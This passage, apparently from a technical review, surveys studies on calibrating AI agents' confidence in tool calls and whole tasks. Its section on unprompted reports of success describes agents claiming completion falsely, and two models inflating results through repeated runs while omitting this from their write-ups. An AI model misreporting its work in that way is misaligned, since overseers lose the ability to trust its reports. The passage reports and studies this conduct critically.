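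On the hardest tasks, about 21 of every 100 outputs are wrong. If the system runs 70 of them and 86% of those are right, about 10 wrong outputs still go through. The 30 it withholds contain about 11 wrong outputs and 19 right ones, whereas a random 30 would contain about 6 wrong ones. So using the score stops roughly half of the mistakes but delays or loses 19 good outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

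These results cover single requests to fairly small models. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) found that such scores carry over unevenly to chains of calls. Users of a closed model that doesn't reveal token probabilities can still compute the discrete entropy from sampled text. With syntax trees, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined tasks.

### Signals from hidden states

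With an open model, a developer can look for signs of uncertainty before the model writes any of the call. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt over two or three example requests for each tool. When a new request was about equally close to two tools' averages, the model was more likely to choose the wrong tool. The difference between the two distances ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models. Comparing the probabilities of the tools' full names did about as well but took more computation. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the figures are rough. The method also covers only the choice of tool, so it would give no warning about the two Annas.

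Healy and colleagues instead trained a classifier on hidden states from the function name, the arguments and the end of the call. It judged 73% to 86% of calls correctly, depending on the model, while checking whether repeated samples agreed was right 94% to 95% of the time. The classifier doesn't need repeated samples, but its accuracy figures may make it look more useful than it is. For Qwen-7B, the results for agreement imply that only about one call in nine was wrong. If the classifier was tested on the same mix, its 74% accuracy was worse than the 89% a system would get by never raising a warning.

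Subramani and colleagues decoded a provisional call from each of the model's intermediate layers and measured how closely it resembled the final call, on the theory that a call that changes sharply in the last few layers deserves less trust. A classifier trained on these similarities and the product of token probabilities had a smoothed expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.05. Two simpler baselines were about as well calibrated, so the layers mainly helped separate right calls from wrong ones.

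### When no available tool fits

Sometimes the right output is no call. Suppose the user wants a refund for a payment to a shop, but the agent's only tool makes transfers. The request includes the shop's name and an amount, which is all the transfer function needs, so the model can easily fill in a call that sends the shop more money.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, tested whether models call a tool that can't serve the request when the request's details match the tool's arguments. They built 5,050 cases with one such tool each, in which details and arguments matched one to one. In one case, the request was about a PlayStation game and the tool looked up Nintendo games. Five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters tried to call the tool in 11% to 42% of cases, but in no more than 0.2% when the researchers paired requests with random tools. Adding more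 matching arguments raised the rate in the matched cases to as much as 90%.

A test of whether the matching arguments were the cause replaced one argument with another that had no match in the request. Erroneous calls fell by 58% for one model and 83% for another. Instructing the models to refuse when no tool was suitable lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points on average. Adjusting the strength of particular attention connections lowered it by 46 points with little effect on ordinary tool use, but this requires access to the models' weights.

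This is a difficult case for G-NLL. The model copies the name and the amount from the request, probably with high confidence, so any doubt can show up only in the decision to make a call and the choice of function. Ye and colleagues' results with unanswerable requests look encouraging, but their test kept only the requests for which a model made a call anyway, and counted all of those calls as errors. One of the unanswerable requests asked for the area of a triangle when the only function computed body mass index. G-NLL may do worse when a tool fits the request as closely as the transfer fits the refund.

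Larger models also make unnecessary calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that top models refrained only 80% of the time on average in the leaderboard's own test of irrelevant tools. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one change that made acting wrong, such as a missing tool, a missing detail or conflicting evidence. A model got a pair right only if it acted on one task and held back on the other, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half. Newer models have since replaced these, but the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so it may not improve as models get better at solving tasks.

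### How tools affect stated confidence

An agent's confidence can also change after it uses a tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool and one trained to do so with reinforcement learning. For questions that all three got wrong, they averaged each version's stated confidence.

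With web search, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training on one set of questions, and from 86% to 97% on another. With a code interpreter for mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to between 87% and 89%, which is still far too high. The researchers argue that search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer seem well supported, while running code gives definite feedback. This explanation is plausible, although the two tools were also used on different kinds of question.

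The researchers then trained search agents with a reward that favoured correct answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. The ECE fell by up to 68% and the AUROC rose by up to 17%, both in relative terms. However, all of this concerns the final answer to a question rather than individual search calls, and a correct call can still return a misleading page.

### What a match with the reference leaves out

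Most figures for tool calls depend on comparison with a reference call, and each reference follows one reading of the request. If the dataset's author took "Anna" to mean Anna Berg and a real user meant Anna Bauer, an estimator can be perfectly calibrated against the reference and still approve the wrong payment. Subramani and colleagues required an exact match, which can also reject good calls, because an argument such as the text of a message has many acceptable values.

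Scoring by match also counts every error as one failure, whatever its consequences. The sculpture lookup with the extra year would probably return only an error message, whereas a transfer to the wrong Anna costs money.

A match also doesn't show what the call does to a live system. If an earlier transfer went through just before the connection failed, a second, identical call pays Anna twice. The model's probabilities can't reveal this unless the agent has looked up the payment history. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, some agents cancelled a flight before checking that a replacement was available. The user had asked for the cancellation but was left with no flight.

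One can judge a call by its outcome instead. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 points where an agent had to decide what to do. From each copy, they had the agent take one of the permitted kinds of action and then finish the task as usual. They recorded whether the task succeeded, what the interaction cost, and whether the agent made an irreversible change without authorisation. Each action ran only once, so some of the 3,115 outcomes may be partly due to chance. The method also requires a developer to be able to copy the environment at every step, which is possible in a simulator but not with a bank's live payment system.

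## Asking an agent whether it will complete a task

When a developer can't copy the environment and try each option, the easiest way to estimate whether an agent will complete a whole task is to ask a model. The developer can ask before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes. The answer is a verbalised confidence, usually a percentage. It has to account for everything that could go wrong between the request and the result, which may be dozens of steps apart.

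### What the assessor sees

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates from all three moments on the same tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the style of SWE-bench. Its solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent running the same model, the assessor, estimated the chance of success. Because both agents used the same model, differences between the estimates reflect what the assessor could see and how the prompt worded the question.

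| When | What the assessor sees | What the estimate could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The task description and the existing code | Whether to give the agent the task |
| At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | The task and the agent's steps so far | Whether to stop early or call in a person |
| After the work | The task, the patch and the changed code | Whether to accept the patch or send it to a reviewer |

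The assessor could read and search the code but not run it, so that it couldn't look up the test results. Its estimates after the work are therefore like a code review done only by reading, and an assessor that could run the project's existing tests might do better. The checkpoints during the work also depend on hindsight, because nobody knows when an agent is a quarter of the way through until it has finished. A live system would have to ask after a fixed number of steps instead.

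### Estimates before and after the work

GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. The assessors expected far higher success rates. The table also includes a third kind of assessment, which prompted the assessor to look for bugs in the finished patch.

| Model | Assessment | Average estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
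| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

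If an assessor gave each model's success rate as its estimate for every task, as assessor B does, its Brier score would be 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every Brier score in the table is worse. Taken at face value, the estimates were less useful than a single success rate from past records.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank tasks by difficulty.

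Part of the overconfidence could come from models favouring their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini assess their own and each other's patches. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so the difference may partly reflect quality. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

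For all three models, the assessor ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though it had less information. This is weak evidence that earlier estimates are better. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). If timing made no difference, the earlier estimate would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight, and the three results aren't really independent because the models worked on the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch didn't noticeably help.

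Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the assessor put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution needed the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, which the browser is built on, and there was no reference to check it against. After the work, the assessor called the patch's logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Any patch has to use some name for the setting, so the presence of a name is no evidence that it is right.

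### Estimates during the work

Confidence fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which was 10 points too low. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

A falling estimate did little to warn of failure, because the average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates even fell a little further on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A rule that stopped any run whose estimate dropped below 20% would probably have stopped successful and failing runs at similar rates. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

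Claude's average then rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch, perhaps because half-finished work, with its failed commands and abandoned ideas, looks worse than a tidy patch.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the working agent itself how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

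The Sonnet models' ranking first improved and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, where it eventually caught up. Most OpenAI models improved only modestly as they worked. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, which surprised Barkan and colleagues.

The two studies differ in models, tasks and prompts, and Kaddour specifically prompted the assessor to consider signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a task therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up, and a developer should check either trend against outcomes before treating it as a sign of how the task is going.

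### Asking the assessor to look for bugs

The standard prompt used after the work asked for the chance that the patch was correct. The bug-hunting prompt told the assessor to find and report problems, such as missed edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate.

In one task, an agent had to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return an additional identifier in its search results. The agent's patch, which failed, added the identifier to the list of fields that the program requests from the search engine. With the standard prompt, the assessor noted that this matched how the code handled other identifiers and put the chance of success at 85%. With the bug-hunting prompt, it also read the function that prepares the results, found that it would leave out the new field, and put the chance at 25%.

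Looking for bugs doesn't always work this well. In another of the study's examples, the bug-hunting assessor listed minor concerns about a patch but still gave it an 85% chance of success, and that patch failed too.

Compared with the standard prompt, the bug-hunting prompt reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed tasks with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%, so a team that merged every patch rated that high would have let through fewer faulty patches. The longer review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

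A lower ECE doesn't prove that the assessor found anything, because if every estimate is too high, subtracting the same amount from each would also lower the ECE. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and for faulty patches.

| Model | Fall for patches that worked | Fall for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
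| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt only made the assessor more pessimistic. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on faulty patches and the AUROC rose, which suggests that searching for bugs produced some real information. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so a larger test could overturn this finding.

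The three models agreed less often when prompted to look for bugs. Before starting work, they gave the same forecast, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those forecasts were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore poor evidence that a patch works, because the models tend to be overconfident about the same tasks.

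### Rescaling the estimates

If the main problem is that every estimate is too high, a developer can correct them afterwards with Platt scaling. For GPT, applying it to the standard estimates lowered the ECE to 0.01 with no extra review, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

Platt scaling with illustrative parameters $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1.1$ turns an estimate of 73% into 35% and one of 90% into 50%. The scaling doesn't change GPT's AUROC of 0.58, though, so most of the corrected estimates will probably be close to the 35% base rate. A manager could use them to predict roughly how many of next month's patches will work, but they would be little help to a reviewer choosing which patches to read.

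The ECE of 0.01 is also too low to expect in practice. On 100 new tasks with a true success rate of 35%, the observed rate will differ from 35% by about 4 points on average through chance alone, so even a perfectly calibrated assessor would usually have an ECE above 0.01. The scaling was probably fitted to the same tasks on which it was scored.

Rescaling needs a record of past estimates and outcomes from the same agent, assessor prompt and kind of work. A benchmark's tests supply the outcomes. A company may have to wait for code review or bug reports, and a patch with a silent defect (an error that the available checks don't reveal) counts as a success until someone finds the defect.

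The correction stops working when the relation between estimates and outcomes changes. Suppose a new version of the agent solves 60% of tasks instead of 35%, and the assessor's estimates still average around 73%. The old correction would then produce estimates about 25 points too low. Harder tasks or stricter tests would make the corrected estimates too high. A correction fitted to one model also cannot be reused for another. The illustrative parameters above turn 77%, Gemini's average estimate after the work, into 38%, although Gemini solved only 22% of the tasks. A team that relies on rescaling should refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the type of work changes, and it will not have calibrated estimates until it has collected enough new outcomes.

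### Whether models act on their forecasts

An overconfident forecast does harm only if it affects what the agent does. Barkan and colleagues first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks without attempting them. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that failing later would be a very costly mistake. Most models ranked the tasks better than chance. Claude models improved from one generation to the next, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

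They then offered each model a series of nine contracts. For each one, the model saw a programming task, stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and earlier results remained in the prompt. With a chance of success $p$, accepting has an expected profit of

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 1 = 2p - 1$$

dollars. At an estimate of 80% this is 60 cents. But the researchers had arranged the contracts so that each model could solve only half of them, which means that accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

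By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more selective, accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the tasks hadn't improved, but that ranking was already better than chance, so the less promising offers it declined would have led to more failures than successes. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even. Even after failing half the time, all the models predicted success rates above 50%.

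The decisions themselves were consistent. For each level of profit so far, $w$, the researchers looked for the cut-off $p_T$ above which a model accepted, and this cut-off correctly predicted most of its choices. At the cut-off, accepting and declining must be equally attractive, so the value $u$ that the model in effect places on money satisfies

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts a task only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70%. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3$, or about −2.3, so a lost dollar counts for about 2.3 times as much as a gained one. All the models were cautious in this sense, but they still accepted too many tasks because they overestimated their chances of success. This suggests that better estimates would lead directly to better decisions.

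That may not carry over to longer tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 computer tasks that couldn't be completed as requested. One was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of the tasks, but it formally abandoned the task for the right reason, without making up a result, in only 41%. In the contract experiment, the model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply. An agent that discovers an obstacle halfway through a task has to interrupt what it is doing, which may be harder.

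Chen and colleagues also separate whether a task is feasible from whether the agent will succeed at it. A low percentage doesn't distinguish the two. If the records never existed, the user needs to know that. If the task is merely too hard for this agent, a stronger agent or a person might manage it. Training or prompting an agent to stop more often can also make it complete fewer feasible tasks. On a set of new customer-service tasks, selecting a version of the agent only for stopping correctly reduced the share of feasible tasks it solved from 59% to 28%.

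### Predicting success from the task and the agent

A predictor can also ignore what the agent reports and use records of which agents solved which tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, a statistical method behind exams such as the SAT, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. They split an agent's ability into that of its model, $\theta_m$, and that of its scaffold, $\theta_s$. (A scaffold is the software around a model that provides its tools and instructions.) If task $j$ has difficulty $\beta_j$, then

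$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}$$

With a model ability of 1.0, a scaffold ability of 0.3 and a difficulty of 1.9, the chance of success is 35%. A scaffold with an ability of 0.9 would raise it to 50%.

A new task has no record from which to compute its difficulty, so the researchers predicted it from the task's features. They had a language model grade each task for qualities such as how much specialist knowledge it required, and they also converted the task's text into a list of numbers representing its content. They then used regression to learn how these features relate to difficulty.

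The predictor's AUROC was 0.76 on held-out SWE-bench Pro tasks. When it was trained on three other benchmarks and tested on all of SWE-bench Pro, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.70.

These figures can't be compared directly with the much lower 0.51 to 0.64 from asking the models. Ge and colleagues pooled the results of many agents, so a predictor can raise its score by telling strong agents from weak ones. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate already reached 0.66 on the new SWE-bench Pro tasks. For a single agent, the same baseline would give every task the same score and have an AUROC of 0.50. The improvement from 0.66 to 0.76 therefore better indicates how much the task features contribute.

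The best predictor also used the reference solution and the tests, which are available for a benchmark but not for a user's new request. With only the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.73, so most of the improvement over the baseline remained. The method also can't handle a model or scaffold with no past results, which is a more serious limitation for a company that switches models often.

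A developer who can read the model's hidden states can also use a probe. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes one that averages the hidden states at the end of an agent's actions and predicts from them whether the task will succeed.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A prediction based on a task's features is the same for every attempt by the same agent, so it can't help a user choose between two of that agent's patches. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) examines whether training an agent to state its confidence overcomes this limitation.

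A small agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, stated a confidence $c$ with every action. Once the attempt had ended, with $y = 1$ for success and $y = 0$ for failure, each statement earned a reward based on the Brier score:

$$r = 1 - (c - y)^2$$

If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. The agent therefore gets the most reward by stating the true chance. Training with variants of this reward on simulated household tasks reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks.

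The agent attempted each task several times, so Hathidara could compare its confidence on successful and failed attempts at the same task. From the first step, the trained agent was less confident on tasks it would fail. Its confidence was much less reliable for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Like the output of the probe that read only a programming prompt, the trained agent's confidence mainly reflects task difficulty, so it is less useful for deciding whether to accept a result.

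The study also suggests that estimates made during a task can seem more informative than they are. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, and did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. An agent that is still working after many steps is often stuck, so the step number alone can help predict failure. Tests of these estimates should therefore compare successes and failures at the same step.

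### Unprompted reports of success

Most users never ask for a percentage. They read the agent's closing message, which usually announces that the task is done.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle orders, purchasing and staff schedules for a fictional company in real business software. A checker then compared the company's database with the correct result. The agents did well on simple jobs and often failed on complicated ones, but almost always reported success.

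One job included a policy of buying only from American suppliers. The software stored each supplier's country, but the agent wrote a program that looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the suppliers' names. The program ran without an error. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the false reports to the feedback agents get. The software rejects a badly formed command at once, but it accepts a valid order that breaks company policy. They also suggest that training on code has taught models to treat a task as complete once the program runs. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

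Agents' reports of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

Newer models still make misleading claims about their own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training language models. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score, and both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out. Without the inflated scores, Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Better calibration wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the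 agents had already noted the inflation in their transcripts but left it out of their reports.

Other errors look more like honest misjudgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

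In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result concerns the quality of the models' work, so it doesn't settle whether the newest models are better calibrated than the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested.

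## Combining uncertainty over many steps

The chance that a whole plan works depends on how likely each step is to work and on how failures at different steps are related. Agents' estimates of their chance of completing a whole task are often far too high, so a developer might prefer to multiply estimates for each step, but those estimates don't include how the failures are related.

### From two steps to twenty

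Suppose a task has two steps and each goes right half the time. If the steps are independent, both go right 25% of the time. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show how wrong this figure can be when the steps aren't independent. If both steps go right on heads and wrong on tails, both go right 50% of the time. If step 1 goes right only on heads and step 2 only on tails, they never both go right. An estimate of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

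For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$,

$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example this is 0.25 + 0.25$\rho$, which runs from 0 to 0.5.

If each step of a twenty-step plan goes right 95% of the time, the chance that all twenty go right can be anything from 0 to 95%, depending on how the failures are spread across runs. If the steps are independent, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all the failures fall in the same runs, 5% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 95% have no mistakes. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, the twenty 5% failure rates add up to 100%, so every run contains exactly one mistake.

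Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Suppose step 1 goes right 95% of the time, and each later step goes right 99% of the time if every earlier step did. After a mistake, later steps go wrong often enough that the overall success rate at each step is still 95%. All twenty steps then go right in 0.95 × 0.99¹⁹, or 78%, of runs, which is more than twice the 36% given by 0.95²⁰.

### Why an agent's mistakes are related

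An agent that misreads a folder's name may search the wrong folder, find nothing and conclude that the files don't exist. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but all of them are wrong. Mistakes also cluster because an agent that finds a task hard is likely to make several in it.

Lin and colleagues measured this clustering in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where the model Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts of up to 50 steps each. They counted a step as right if it didn't increase the number of steps the task still needed, as computed by the simulator's planner. Multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps gave 49%, but the measured chance of getting that far without a wrong step was 62%. At fifty steps, the product was 14% and the measured chance was 27%.

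Some of the difference arises because games vary in difficulty. When the researchers compared only repeated attempts at the same game, the correlation between a step and the steps before it was 0.04. Under two stricter definitions of a right step, it was 0.18 and 0.40, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on what counts as a mistake.

Agents also repair some mistakes, so the chance of success can be higher than the chance that every step goes right. For example, an agent may open the wrong file, then the right one, and still complete the task. In ALFWorld, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of the runs that contained a mistake. Yet only about 10% of those runs succeeded, compared with an inferred rate of nearly 80% for runs without a mistake. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent spent undoing the damage, since each run had a fixed step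 limit. Harder games may also contribute, since they would cause both more mistakes and more failures. The agent's average stated confidence in its first mistaken action was 86%.

### Step calibration and trajectory calibration

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for trajectories. Step calibration applies the usual condition to single steps. For example, 80% of the steps given a confidence of 80% should go right.

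A trajectory estimator $\hat{R}(h_t)$ uses the history $h_t$, meaning everything that has happened up to step $t$, to estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. With $y$ for the final outcome, it is calibrated if

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r) = r \quad \text{for every } r \text{ that occurs and for each } t \text{ separately}$$

The condition must hold separately at each step number, across all runs that reach that step. An estimator that is too cautious at early steps and too confident at later ones therefore fails it, even if its errors average out.

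The researchers also derive a limit on how wrong multiplication can be. Let $p_t$ be the rate at which step $t$ goes right overall, and $q_t$ the rate among runs in which every earlier step went right. The chance $R$ that all $T$ steps go right is exactly the product of the $q_t$. Using the $p_t$ instead causes an error of at most

$$\left\lvert R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \right\rvert \le \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lvert q_t - p_t \rvert$$

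If one coin flip decides whether both steps succeed or both fail, $q_2$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0.5, so the limit on the error is 0.5 and the actual error is 0.25. In the household tasks, the limit at twenty steps was 0.23 and the actual error was 0.13. By fifty steps the limit had grown to 0.76, which is too loose to be useful.

This limit applies to true success rates, but a developer would usually multiply stated confidences, which can be wrong. If every step goes right 95% of the time but the agent states 98%, the product after twenty independent steps is 67% instead of 36%. Lin and colleagues found that the error grew in this way when they gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over the chain. Overconfidence about steps makes the product too high and clustered failures make it too low, so the two errors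 can partly cancel, but a developer can't count on that without checking the product against outcomes.

The definition of a right step also matters. Cancelling a flight succeeds as a single step even if no replacement is available and the trip is now impossible. A stricter definition could count a step as right only if the task can still succeed afterwards. A task would then succeed exactly when all its steps were right, but nobody can observe whether a step is right in this sense while the agent is working, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating whether the task will succeed.

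### Calibration during a run

Lin and colleagues propose the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE) to measure trajectory calibration. It pairs the estimated chance of success at chosen points in each run, called checkpoints, with the run's final outcome, so individual steps need no labels. The TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE computed over all these pairs together.

Pooling the checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose an agent always estimates a 60% chance of success. At early checkpoints 80% of the runs succeed, and at an equal number of late checkpoints 40% do. The TC-ECE is zero, although the agent is 20 points off at every checkpoint. The researchers therefore also report the average estimate minus the success rate for each part of the run. A positive gap means overconfidence.

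The researchers tested two models on questions that required searching documents and two on the household tasks. Runs were limited to 6 steps for the questions and 50 for the household tasks. At each step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task. The researchers compared these estimates with a baseline that estimated this chance from the step number alone and was fitted to the outcomes of other runs.

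| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, search | 66% | −10 points | +29 points | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, search | 72% | +25 points | +61 points | Higher than the baseline | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 points | +42 points | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 points | +83 points | 0.29 | 0.77 |

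Stated confidence ranked runs clearly better than the step number only for Gemini, whose runs were so short and similar that the step number was almost useless. In the household tasks, the step number was informative because successful runs tended to finish early. The Llama model's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed, so ranking by it was worse than ranking at random.

All four models became more overconfident towards the end, partly because runs still going at late steps were more likely to fail and the models didn't lower their estimates enough. Gemini's late overconfidence was measured at only 13 checkpoints, and the household results come from fairly small models. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, confidence fell as the work went on, so the amount of late overconfidence probably varies with the task.

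For Qwen2.5-32B, the TC-ECE was 0.125, an average over underconfidence early in the run and overconfidence late in it. Rescaling the estimates with the same correction at every checkpoint reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A team that wants to use such estimates to decide when to stop a failing run should therefore check calibration at late steps separately.

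The step number is a strong baseline for predicting an agent's outcome, but a trained agent's confidence can provide information beyond it. Hathidara statistically removed the effects of step number and output length from the confidence of agents trained to predict their own outcomes. The remaining confidence signal still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 across three environments, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained agent.

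### Estimating success from the whole run

A developer can also score a finished run as a whole. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan compared several ways of doing this with five models on four sets of 50 to 200 tasks. Three of the sets simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The table gives each method's AUROC averaged over the combinations of model and task set, using the variant that did best in each combination. Choosing the best variant each time inflates every method's score, especially for methods with many variants.

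| Evidence | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own run | One call | 0.69 |
| Similar actions in repeated runs | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Similar closing messages in repeated runs | Three runs and a small model | 0.60 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs, according to a judge model | Three runs and three calls | 0.69 |

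Token probabilities were unreliable because the results depended on how the researchers combined the steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, averaging all the actions' probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first action's gave 0.23. Of 240 combinations of score, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. A team that picks a rule for combining steps without testing it on its own tasks could therefore trust the wrong runs.

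One measure of how similar the actions in two runs are divides the number of different tools used in both runs by the number used in either. If one run looks up a booking and cancels it, and another does the same but also searches for flights, the similarity is 2/3. The measure ignores arguments, so it would count transfers to Anna Berg and Anna Bauer as the same action.

Agreement between runs is also unreliable when an agent usually fails in the same way. GPT-4o-mini solved only 11% of the telecoms tasks, so the judge model mostly compared failures with each other, and its AUROC was 0.34. Outside a simulator, repeating a run may be impossible because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a second run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment again.

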